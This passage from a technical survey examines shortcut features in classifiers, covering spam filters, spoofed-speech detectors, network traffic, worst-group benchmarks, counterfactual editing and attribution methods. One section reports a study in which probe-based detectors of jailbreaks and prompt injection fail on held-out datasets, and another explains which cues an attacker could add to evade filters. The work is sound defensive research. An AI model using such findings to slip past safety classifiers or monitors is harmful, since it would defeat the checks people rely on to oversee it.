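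Deleting the easy examples can replace one cue with another. If a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in the other two classes and becomes a cue for those. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind of leak in data written by language models instead of crowd workers. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's sentences also worked better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so the models' sentences seem to share patterns. If that holds more widely, an attacker who studies one classifier trained on synthetic text could learn something about others.

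### Should any single word predict the label?

Association tests produce long lists of words, and somebody has to decide which associations are spurious. Gardner and colleagues propose treating all of them as spurious in language understanding tasks. They call such a task a competency problem, meaning that no single feature carries any information about the label, so with two labels $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader judges the whole sentence because the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic one. On this view, the correlation reflects how people write reviews rather than what the sentences mean.

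They also show why real datasets depart from this ideal. Suppose a person collecting examples starts from a balanced source but discards a fraction $r$ of the examples in which a certain word appears with the negative label, perhaps without noticing. Of every two examples with the word, one positive and one negative, the positive one stays and the negative one stays with probability $1-r$. The share of positives among the remaining examples is therefore

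$$p(y=1 \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.1$, the share is 52.6%, and the test would usually detect this bias after about 9,000 occurrences. Collecting more data in the same way makes the estimate of the share more precise but does not reduce the bias.

When Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, it flagged words including "for" and "to", which were associated with the neutral label. They then checked whether a trained model had learned such associations by giving it single-word inputs. On average, the model's probability for the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a high $z$ than for words with a low $z$. For a second model, trained on a different inference dataset, the difference was 2 points. These figures show that the models learned the associations, but because one-word inputs are very unlike normal ones, they don't show how much the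 associations matter in a full sentence.

The argument is less convincing for spam. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word "amazing" is sensible if the goal is just to sort film reviews, and a spam filter has a similar goal. By their criterion, "though" and the name of the advertised drug are equally spurious. The criterion also can't rank features by how easily a spammer could add or remove them.

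Passing the test doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Suppose the greeting and sign-off are always both formal or both casual in legitimate messages, while in spam one is always formal and the other casual. If formal greetings and formal sign-offs are each equally common in both classes, each has an odds ratio of 1, but the two together determine the label. A classifier trained only on greetings and sign-offs would find this shortcut if it could learn combinations of features.

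### Silence in speech-spoofing data

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges to build systems that tell genuine recordings from synthetic or converted speech. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that genuine recordings in the 2019 dataset had longer silences at the beginning and end. The length of the silence alone was often enough to tell genuine recordings from fake ones. Speech synthesisers usually produce no such silence, because developers trim it from their training data.

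Müller and colleagues trained a small network to detect fake recordings using only the length of the opening silence, in seconds. Its equal error rate was 15.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected.

They also tested full detectors. The error rate of one rose from 7.4% on the original test recordings to 35.3% after they trimmed the silence. Three full detectors retrained on trimmed audio had error rates of 26% to 27%, worse than the network given only the length of the silence. However, trimming also removes the faint background noise in the silence, which can be a legitimate sign of a real microphone, so the increase in errors overstates how much the detectors relied on length alone. The challenge organisers make the same distinction in *ASVspoof 2021*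 (2022), where they say that the contents of non-speech intervals can help to identify genuine speech but their length is an artefact of the database.

The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech model. When they trimmed silence from only the test audio, the equal error rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

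Trimming shows that a detector uses silence, but an attacker would add silence to a fake. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding four seconds of silence to the fake recordings only. They scored detectors with a detection cost, a weighted measure of both kinds of error in which lower is better. The costs after adding silence in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

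| Training | Original cost | Silence added at the end | Silence added at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data, with added noise | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 2019 data, with silence trimming and other changes | 0.203 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 2019 and newer data, with added noise | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Rubio and colleagues emphasise the relative increase, which is more than 40-fold for the first detector and under 50% for the one trained with trimming, and conclude that trimming removed the shortcut. But the detector trained with trimming initially made so many errors that it was still the worst of the three after the silence was added. The relative increase measures how much a detector depended on silence, while the final cost is closer to what matters to an attacker. The figures for silence at the start are harder to interpret because the detectors take in only about four seconds of audio, so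 the silence may have pushed out most of the speech.

The newer data came from ASVspoof 5, whose organisers trimmed silence from the evaluation recordings but not the training recordings. Adding this data to the training set made silence an even better predictor of the label in that set. Even so, the resulting detector was damaged less than the one trained on the 2019 data alone, though it still depended on silence.

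### Header fields in encrypted traffic

Network operators use classifiers to recognise malware or particular applications in encrypted traffic. The contents are unreadable, so the classifiers depend on packet headers and timing. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for shortcuts in 19 public datasets by scoring every header field against the label. Their statistic is adjusted mutual information:

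$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - E[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\} - E[I(X;Y)]}$$

Mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, and $H$ is the uncertainty in each variable on its own. We subtract $E[I]$, the value expected from random shuffling, because a field with thousands of distinct values, such as an address, will seem informative by chance. A score near 0 means the association is no stronger than chance would produce, and the maximum is 1.

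An analyst then examines the highest-scoring fields and sorts them by what they mean. IP addresses and port numbers scored highly in all three tasks, often because the people who built the dataset had used them to assign the labels. Raw sequence numbers and timestamps identify the session a packet came from. Other fields reflect the state of the network. For example, the distribution of TCP window size (the amount of data a machine is ready to receive) differed greatly between a fast, stable connection and a slow, unreliable one, even for the same applications.

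Wang and colleagues blanked out the suspicious fields in six datasets and retrained two kinds of classifier. Blanking addresses and ports lowered accuracy every time, for example from 88.5% to 83.1% for a neural network on one VPN dataset. They report the same for the server name, but their results table shows accuracy rising in several cases when that field was blanked. Blanking timestamps, sequence numbers or window size usually had small, inconsistent effects. The classifiers therefore did not need many of the fields that predicted the label.

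Wang and colleagues don't recommend deleting every such field. A server name can be a valid signal for recognising an ordinary application, whose developers have no reason to disguise it, but a fragile one for detecting malware, whose operators can change it. The server name can correlate equally strongly with the label in both cases.

### Benchmarks that break the correlation

Once a classifier is trained, the developer can also assemble examples in which the usual correlation fails and check whether its accuracy falls on them.

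Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. The exceptions, such as a waterbird on land, help test whether a classifier relies on the background. HANS, a test set by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, tests whether a model relies on the rule that a hypothesis follows from a premise if it uses the same words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. CivilComments-WILDS contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and measures accuracy separately for comments that mention particular identity groups.

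Waterbirds and CivilComments-WILDS sort examples into groups $g = (y, a)$, where $y$ is the label and $a$ is the proxy feature. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy:

$$\min_{g}\ \Pr\left(f(x) = y \mid g\right)$$

Jiang and colleagues give the equivalent for training, the highest average loss in any group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little influence on it. Average accuracy hides failures in the same way. Suppose a filter produces these results on the 2,000 messages from the earlier table:

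| Group | Messages | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, with the word | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Legitimate, without it | 600 | 582 | 97% |
| Spam, without it | 960 | 950 | 99% |
| Spam, with the word | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| **All** | **2,000** | **1,938** | **96.9%** |

The filter is right 96.9% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy is 25%. That group has only 40 messages, so the 25% figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

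A test set can also reverse the correlation. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, used a dataset of texts labeled with four emotions. They added the word "honestly" to the training texts at a rate that depended on the label, ranging from none of the neutral texts to all of the excited ones. They tested models on texts with the same pattern and on texts with the pattern reversed. BERT, a language model from 2018, fell from 91% accuracy to 20%, which is below random guessing. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, fell from 0.71 to 0.49 on macro F1, a score that gives each class equal weight.

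These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern across shortcuts is more informative. Larger models were not consistently more robust, and Llama 3 was less robust than its predecessor to some subtle cues, such as an author's writing style. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better model may detect more cues. The gap usually shrank when they weakened the correlation in the training data, which supports checking the data for associations first.

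### Leaving out a whole dataset

Grouping examples by a proxy feature requires someone to have labelled that feature. An alternative is to group examples by their source. Fomin (2026) applied this method in *When Benchmarks Lie* to detectors of three kinds of malicious prompts: requests for harmful content, attempts to bypass a language model's safety rules ("jailbreaks"), and instructions hidden in emails or other data that the model processes ("prompt injection").

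Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detector was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations while the model processes a prompt. Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts. All the Enron emails are benign, for example, so a detector can classify them correctly by recognising office emails from the early 2000s.

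Standard cross-validation splits the pooled examples at random, so the detector trains on part of every dataset and is tested on the rest. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the detector on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin compared the two methods by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one.

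| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

At an AUC of 0.996, the detector misranks about 1 in 250 pairs of a positive and a negative example, compared with about 1 in 11 at 0.912. Official test sets didn't reveal the problem because they came from the same sources as the training data. On one dataset of jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out of training. On another, the difference was only 1.2 points. The gap also appeared in datasets containing both classes, so single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation.

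Results for the same dataset varied greatly between models. The detector caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are hidden in the output of software tools, with Llama-3.1-8B, but none with the smallest Qwen model. A detector that generalises well with one language model therefore may not do so with another.

To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which a person can interpret. The detector gives feature $j$ a weight $w_j$ when trained on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ is missing. The feature's retention is

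$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a weight of 4 stays near 4 whichever dataset is left out, retention is close to 1. If leaving out one dataset reduces the weight to 0.4, retention is 0.1. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure is sensitive to the threshold, ranging from 14% with a threshold of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

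Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts fired much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so a simple association test would have accepted them as good features, even though their weights depended on one dataset. That dependence doesn't always make a feature spurious. For example, six of the 14 shortcuts depended on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, and almost all the password attacks in the benchmark came from it. A feature that really detects such attacks would also lose its weight if Mosscap were missing.

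Removing all 14 shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with about 6% by chance, so the information is spread across many features.

Fomin also tried seven ways of making the detector generalise better:

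| Intervention | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign examples | 0.0 |
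| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Removing the directions that identify the dataset helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Accuracy rose by 21 points on a collection of email attacks and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so deleting one also damages the other.

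The detector can still be useful despite its low scores. When Fomin set it to the same false-alarm rate as LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, the detector caught 60% of attacks hidden in data, while LlamaGuard caught 27%. LlamaGuard was much better on plainly harmful requests, catching 97% of them compared with the detector's 64%.

### Why a group gap does not measure exploitability

A large gap between groups suggests that the classifier relies on something it shouldn't. These benchmarks don't include the information needed to estimate how easily an attacker could exploit that reliance.

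In the spam example, the filter caught 25% of the spam containing the word, but a spammer who added the word to every message wouldn't necessarily get 75% of them delivered. The 40 messages that already contained it may have come from more careful senders and looked legitimate in other ways too. Isolating the word's effect requires adding it to other spam and running the filter again.

Worst-group accuracy also treats missed spam and blocked legitimate mail alike. If the worst group had been legitimate mail without the word, the filter would be annoying its users, but a spammer would gain nothing directly. Nor does the gap between groups measure how hard a feature is to fake. In the emotion dataset of Zhou and colleagues, reversing the correlation with an author's style lowered Llama 3's macro F1 by 0.37 points, while reversing the correlation with the word "honestly" lowered it by 0.23.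 An analyst ranking shortcuts by the gap would deal with style first, although an attacker would have to rewrite the whole text to imitate a style and would need to add only one word to exploit "honestly".

Average measures such as AUC leave out the threshold an attacker has to cross. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so no fixed setting suits them all. A threshold of 0.5, for example, is too lenient for the datasets at the low end. Fomin states that leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt, so a detector with a small gap may still be easy to evade.

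The main limitation is that the analyst has to choose the groups in advance, while an attacker can use any cue that works. Some cues are too rare for anyone to have listed. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri added a fixed pattern of random noise to a few images of one class in training sets of at least 50,000 images. As few as one to three such images made the trained network noticeably more likely to assign other images to that class when they carried the pattern. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, a pattern that appears three times would fall entirely in one given class by chance once in a thousand times, so a test that corrects for thousands of candidate features wouldn't flag it. An attacker without access to the training data would also have trouble finding such a pattern, unless they could query the classifier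 and watch how its answers changed.

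## Editing inputs to see whether the prediction changes

A tester can find out what a word contributes to a filter's decision by adding it to messages that lack it, or removing it from messages that contain it, and running the filter again. If nothing else in the message changes, any difference in the output comes from the word. Researchers call the altered input a counterfactual edit.

### Making the edit

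Suppose the tester suspects that a friendly greeting makes a filter more likely to accept a message. They collect 200 spam messages without a greeting and add one to each, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Someone then checks that each edited message is still spam, because a classifier should change its answer when the true label changes. This check can be hard, since even minor changes to a text can drastically alter its meaning (*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, 2025).

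The tester then runs both versions of each message and records the change in the predicted probability of a label $y$, here "legitimate":

$$\Delta p_j = p(y \mid x_j') - p(y \mid x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the original message and $x_j'$ the edited one. Comparing each message with its own edited copy removes the large differences between messages. If the average change is 10 percentage points and the changes have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for 200 pairs is about 2.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

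An average change of 10 points doesn't show whether any messages got past the filter. Every message's score might have moved by 10 points without any of them passing, or one message in ten might have gone from almost certain rejection to almost certain acceptance, and only the latter helps a spammer.

### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, defined a measure that counts changed decisions. Take the inputs that lack a cue $c$ and that the classifier $f$ doesn't assign to class $j$. The spurious score is the share of them that the classifier assigns to $j$ once the tester adds the cue:

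$$SC_{c,j} = \Pr\left[f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\right]$$

If a filter blocks 500 messages and lets 150 of them through after the tester adds a greeting, the score for the greeting is 0.3.

Adebayo and colleagues needed classifiers whose faults they knew in advance, partly for a user study of explanation methods. They pasted a cue, such as a hospital tag, onto the training images of one class only. They called the resulting classifier "spurious" if its score for the cue was above 0.85, and "normal" if its scores for all the cues and classes were below 0.1.

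This measure is the closest so far to an attacker's own test. A spammer also starts with blocked messages, adds something and counts how many get through. To match the attacker's situation fully, the tester should use only real spam and discard edits that would ruin the sales pitch.

However, the cut-off of 0.1 is too high for security. With a score of 0.09, just under it, a spammer with a million blocked messages could get 90,000 of them delivered by adding a free phrase. The score also leaves out the cost of faking the cue. If the attacker pays for every attempt, the expected cost of each extra success is the cost of adding the cue divided by its score. A cue that costs 0.01 and has a score of 0.09 gives a success for about 0.11, while one that costs 2 and has a score of 0.9 gives a success for about 2.22, so the cue with the lower score is about twenty times cheaper to exploit.

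### Adding a cue and removing it

Removing a cue from inputs that have it can give a very different answer from adding it to inputs that lack it. Suppose a filter computes the log odds that a message is legitimate as $-1 + 4a + 4b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if their cue is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Edit | Log odds | Probability of "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove $a$ while $b$ is present | 7 → 3 | 0.999 → 0.953 |
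| Add $a$ to a message with neither | −1 → 3 | 0.27 → 0.95 |

Removing the cue $a$ lowers the probability by less than 5 points and doesn't change the decision, while adding it raises the probability by 68 points and gets the message delivered. Removing $a$ has little effect because the probability is already high when $b$ is present. Auditors who only remove cues could therefore conclude that $a$ is harmless, even though a spammer who typed it into a message would get that message delivered.

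In this example, the log odds change by 4 in both cases, so a tester who can read the filter's raw score would see that the cue has the same weight in each. Reading the raw score isn't enough for a deep network, where one cue's effect on the score can depend on the other cues.

Adding one cue at a time can also miss cues that change the prediction only in combination. Suppose the log odds are $-5 + 4a + 4b$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the corresponding cue is present and 0 otherwise. On messages that contain neither cue, adding either one raises the probability from 0.007 to only 0.27, so both have a spurious score of zero. Adding both raises it to 0.95. A tester should therefore try combinations, at least of the cues that are easy to fake.

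In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) distinguish an attribute's average effect on inputs that have it from its average effect on inputs that lack it, and warn that the two "can differ substantially". They study reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, but the distinction applies to any classifier.

A similar difference appears in hate-speech detection. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, took hateful test sentences about women or Muslims and measured two quantities. Necessity is how often the prediction changes when the tester replaces the group's name. Sufficiency is how often the prediction stays "hateful" when the tester keeps the name and replaces other words with text from a language model trained on harmless posts. One classifier, trained on tweets, gave these results:

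| Group named | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |

Only replacing the names would make the two words look almost equally important. The sufficiency test, which is like adding the word to a harmless sentence, shows a difference between them that matters to people who write about Muslims.

The right test depends on what the attacker would do. An attacker who pads spam with innocent words adds cues for "legitimate", so the tester should add them too. Removing a word is a good test when the attacker would respell a word that gives spam away, since respelling it removes a cue for "spam".

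### Automating the test for text

A tester has to think of a cue before editing it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated both steps for text classifiers. They showed the language model GPT-4o 5,000 training examples from MultiNLI, the collection of premise and hypothesis pairs, in batches of 40 and without their labels. The model proposed surface patterns and wrote each as a rule, a line of code that returns true or false for any input. One rule checks whether the hypothesis contains a word such as "no" or "never". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the rules against their actual output, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After removing near-duplicates, Ravuru and Srivastava had 172 rules left from 625 proposals.

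They then tested each rule for an association with each label on 70% of the examples, correcting for the number of tests. A rule had to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass again on the remaining 30%. They ranked the rules that passed by a mix of odds ratio, coverage (how many examples with the label match the rule) and precision (how many matches have the label), and kept the top ten.

So far the procedure had only examined the data. To screen for use by a trained model, Ravuru and Srivastava looked at examples where the cue was present but the true label was a different one, and checked whether the model still favored the cue's label. All ten cues passed, but such examples may differ in other ways too, so the researchers went on to edit inputs:

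1. GPT-4o rewrote an input to remove the cue while keeping the true label. Swapping in a synonym that the rule didn't list was not allowed.
2. The rule itself checked that the cue was gone.
3. Qwen3-32B judged the label of the new text without being told what it should be. If the edit failed either check, GPT-4o received the feedback and tried again.
4. The researchers ran the classifier on the original and the edited text. They confirmed a cue if removing it lowered the probability of its label by more than 3 points on average, with $p < 0.01$ in a paired test.

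The whole run cost less than $10 in model fees. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the final step on three trained copies of BERT and three of RoBERTa, a 2019 model based on BERT. They confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table lists five of the ten cues, and the changes it shows appear to be those for BERT.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Mean change (points) | Confirmed on |
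|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

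A cue's odds ratio did not reliably predict its effect on the model. Sharing more than two words had the largest effect of all ten cues, though its odds ratio was only 3.49. The three cues confirmed only on BERT changed RoBERTa's probability by less than 3 points, so two models trained on the same data can rely on different cues.

Ravuru and Srivastava also conclude from the last row that neither model exploits the cue with the highest odds ratio. The evidence for this is weak because the test had only 27 pairs, and the average change of 7.4 points is about as large as for some confirmed cues. They calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. That figure is consistent with a 5% significance level, but at their own 1% level the chance falls to about one in seven, and a reliable test would need well over 100 pairs. Every hypothesis that matches this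 rule also contains a negation word, and both models use negation words, so the result leaves open whether the particular combination adds anything.

### No confirmed cues in film reviews

On two sets of film reviews, the procedure found words such as "superb" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five cues in the first set and eight in the second had enough examples for an editing test on BERT. The researchers confirmed none of them. Removing a cue changed the probability by an average of 0.3 points in the first set and 0.7 in the second.

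Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct outcome, since sentiment words express what the label measures, and they suggest that the model has learned to ignore these particular words. But it would be odd for a sentiment classifier to ignore "terrible". More likely, as in the log-odds example, the classifier stays confident without the missing word because the edited review must still be negative and so contains other signs of a negative opinion. Reviews in the larger set average more than 200 words, which leaves plenty of these signs. When the researchers instead erased the directions linked to these cues from BERT's internal activations, accuracy on that set fell from 92% to 72%.

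None of the edits in the study add a cue, so the film-review result doesn't show whether inserting "superb" would raise a bad review's score.

### Toxic comments

For the online comments in CivilComments-WILDS, the researchers confirmed all ten cues on both models, and the changes were much larger than for MultiNLI. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's predicted probability of "toxic" by 43 percentage points, removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered it by 52, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. The rules covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked in the dataset, although the procedure did not use those annotations. A list of the ten single words most associated with toxicity contained only insults.

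Insults are arguably a core feature here, because an insult can be what makes a comment toxic. An automated search for patterns can't separate core features from others, but it doesn't need to if the aim is to anticipate evasion. The edits were supposed to preserve the label, so a large fall in probability means that removing a few words from a toxic comment can greatly lower its toxicity score.

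These figures can overstate a single cue's effect. When several cues appeared in one comment, GPT-4o removed them together, and each cue whose rule no longer matched was credited with the whole change. Suppose the log odds are $-1 + 8b$, so that cue $a$ has no effect. Removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.27, and $a$ is credited with 73 points. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe their figures as upper limits on what each cue contributes. In a stricter test that removed one cue and kept the others, nine of the ten cues still passed on BERT, and interjections failed ($p = 0.068$). But when only one cue is removed, the remaining cues can again hide its effect, so it makes sense to report both tests.

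The researchers also used the rules to form groups of examples and retrained BERT's final layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier work reached with hand-labeled groups. Using only the nine cues that passed the stricter test gave 71.8%, and using all ten gave 70.7%, a difference within the variation between training runs.

Reducing reliance on a cue can also help an attacker. With a different retraining method, the classifier that used these rules was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities than classifiers that used simpler lists of cues, but 0.9 to 5.9 points less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. A developer who wants fewer false alarms might accept letting more abuse through.

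### Editing images

Changing a person's eyebrows in a photograph without changing anything else is much harder than inserting or deleting words. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) used StyleGAN, an image generator that builds each picture from thousands of numerical settings. Many of these settings control a single recognisable property, such as lighting or face shape.

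The tool Detect generates an image and estimates which settings most affect the classifier's score. It changes these one at a time, in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence, and keeps those that reduce the score by at least 40%. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then compares the images before and after each change to check whether the property the classifier is supposed to detect has changed. If it hasn't, the tool marks the setting as spurious.

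Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers that detect whether a person is wearing glasses. ResNet50, trained in full on the task, was 99.7% accurate. SWAG ViT, which kept its pretrained layers fixed and learned only a new final part, was 99.2% accurate. Despite their similar accuracy, 65% of the settings that strongly affected ResNet50 were relevant to glasses, compared with 41% for SWAG ViT. ResNet50 responded to details such as eyebrow height and clothing, and SWAG ViT to face width, lighting and exposure.

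The percentages count all settings equally, regardless of how easily someone could change them. A person can easily adjust the lighting, for example, but not the width of their face. The properties are also imperfectly separated. When a change added or removed glasses but also slightly altered the eyebrows, the researchers counted it as relevant and ignored the side effect.

### Edits that change more than the cue

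Language models also make unwanted changes when they rewrite text, which can badly distort a measurement. Reber and colleagues added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be close to zero. But when GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone comparing those two scores would wrongly conclude that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

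The solution is to have the language model rewrite the text a second time to restore the vowel, then compare the two rewritten versions. In this example, both have correct spelling and both scored −5.6, so the apparent effect disappears. Across the dataset, the double rewrite gave an effect near zero however many spelling mistakes the researchers had added. The method works if the unwanted changes are similar whether the rewrite removes or restores the cue, and if they add to the score independently of the cue. The second condition fails for probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a tester should use raw scores where possible.

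Ravuru and Srivastava didn't use a second rewrite, but a human reviewer checked 100 of their accepted edits. The edits had removed the cue in 98 cases and preserved the label in 94, including 45 of the 50 from MultiNLI. If one edit in ten really changed the label, and the classifier correctly lowered its probability by 80 points each time, the average would fall by 8 points even if the classifier didn't rely on the cue. Several of the confirmed cues have effects of about that size. This is a worst case, because the five MultiNLI failures were borderline (for example, "never" became "rarely"), and a more lenient reviewer would have accepted them all.

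Image edits have a similar weakness. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes objects from pictures with a diffusion model, another type of image generator. The model may also alter statistical details too fine to see. As a control, the study passes pictures through the generator without removing anything, to isolate the effect of regeneration. A manual audit of 141 examples still found errors in about 12% of the edits or their descriptions.

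Deleting a word can leave a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, and Balkır and colleagues point out that the classifier may then be reacting to the strangeness rather than to the missing word. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises random word insertions for the same reason and compares similar examples from real datasets instead. That is good practice for explaining how a classifier treats ordinary inputs, but a security test limited to such examples would leave out the inputs that matter most, since attackers don't have to write natural text. If a clumsy insertion gets spam delivered, the weakness is real even if the tester has misidentified its cause. The clumsiness matters to the attacker only if it puts off readers or alerts another defence.

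### Cues that nobody proposed

Someone has to name the cue before a spurious score can be computed, and plausible guesses are often wrong. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) shows this in experiments on language models. Its false claims about what drives a model's behavior come from edits that an investigator thought worth trying but that changed the rate of the behavior by 15 points or less. Some of the edits that did change the behavior were hard to foresee. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range.

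Automation produces a longer list of guesses, but the list is still incomplete. Ravuru and Srivastava's rules can't express a topic or a writing style, and a cue must appear often enough in 5,000 examples to pass a statistical test. The list also depends on which language model generates it. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, eight of the top ten cues were similar, but the new list lacked two of the rules that compare the premise with the hypothesis.

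## Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's output for one input among the parts of that input, such as the words of a message or the pixels of a picture. For pictures, analysts usually display the shares as a heatmap, in which brighter areas have larger shares. An analyst can look at the parts with the largest shares without having suspected any of them beforehand. Feature attribution therefore seems to avoid a limit of editing tests, which measure only the cues that somebody has thought to edit.

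### How the methods compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output $f(x)$ changes when feature $x_j$ changes slightly. Once a classifier is confident, slight changes have little effect on its output. The earlier filter, with log odds of $-1 + 4a + 4b$, gives a message with both cues a 0.999 probability of being legitimate. The gradient of that probability for each cue is only 0.004, although the two cues are the whole reason the probability is high.

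Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path to the input from a baseline $z$, which stands for "no information" (a black picture, for example):

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - z_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(z + \alpha(x - z)\big)\,d\alpha$$

If the baseline is a message with neither cue, each of the filter's two cues gets an attribution of 0.365. The attributions add up to 0.73, the difference in probability between a message with both cues and one with neither.

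LIME needs only the classifier's answers. For a text, it makes perhaps a thousand copies of the message, masks random words in each and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain, and the weights of $g$ are the scores. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the calculation as

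$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,\big[f(x') - g(x')\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $\pi_x(x')$ gives more weight to copies $x'$ that resemble the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises explanations that use many words.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present and baseline values replace the rest. With a set $N$ of $n$ features, the share of feature $j$ is

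$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

If features are added one at a time in random order, $\phi_j$ is the average change in the output when feature $j$ is added. The number of feature sets doubles with each additional feature, so software estimates the sum from a sample of them. One method, Kernel SHAP, does this by fitting a linear model as LIME does, but with weights from game theory.

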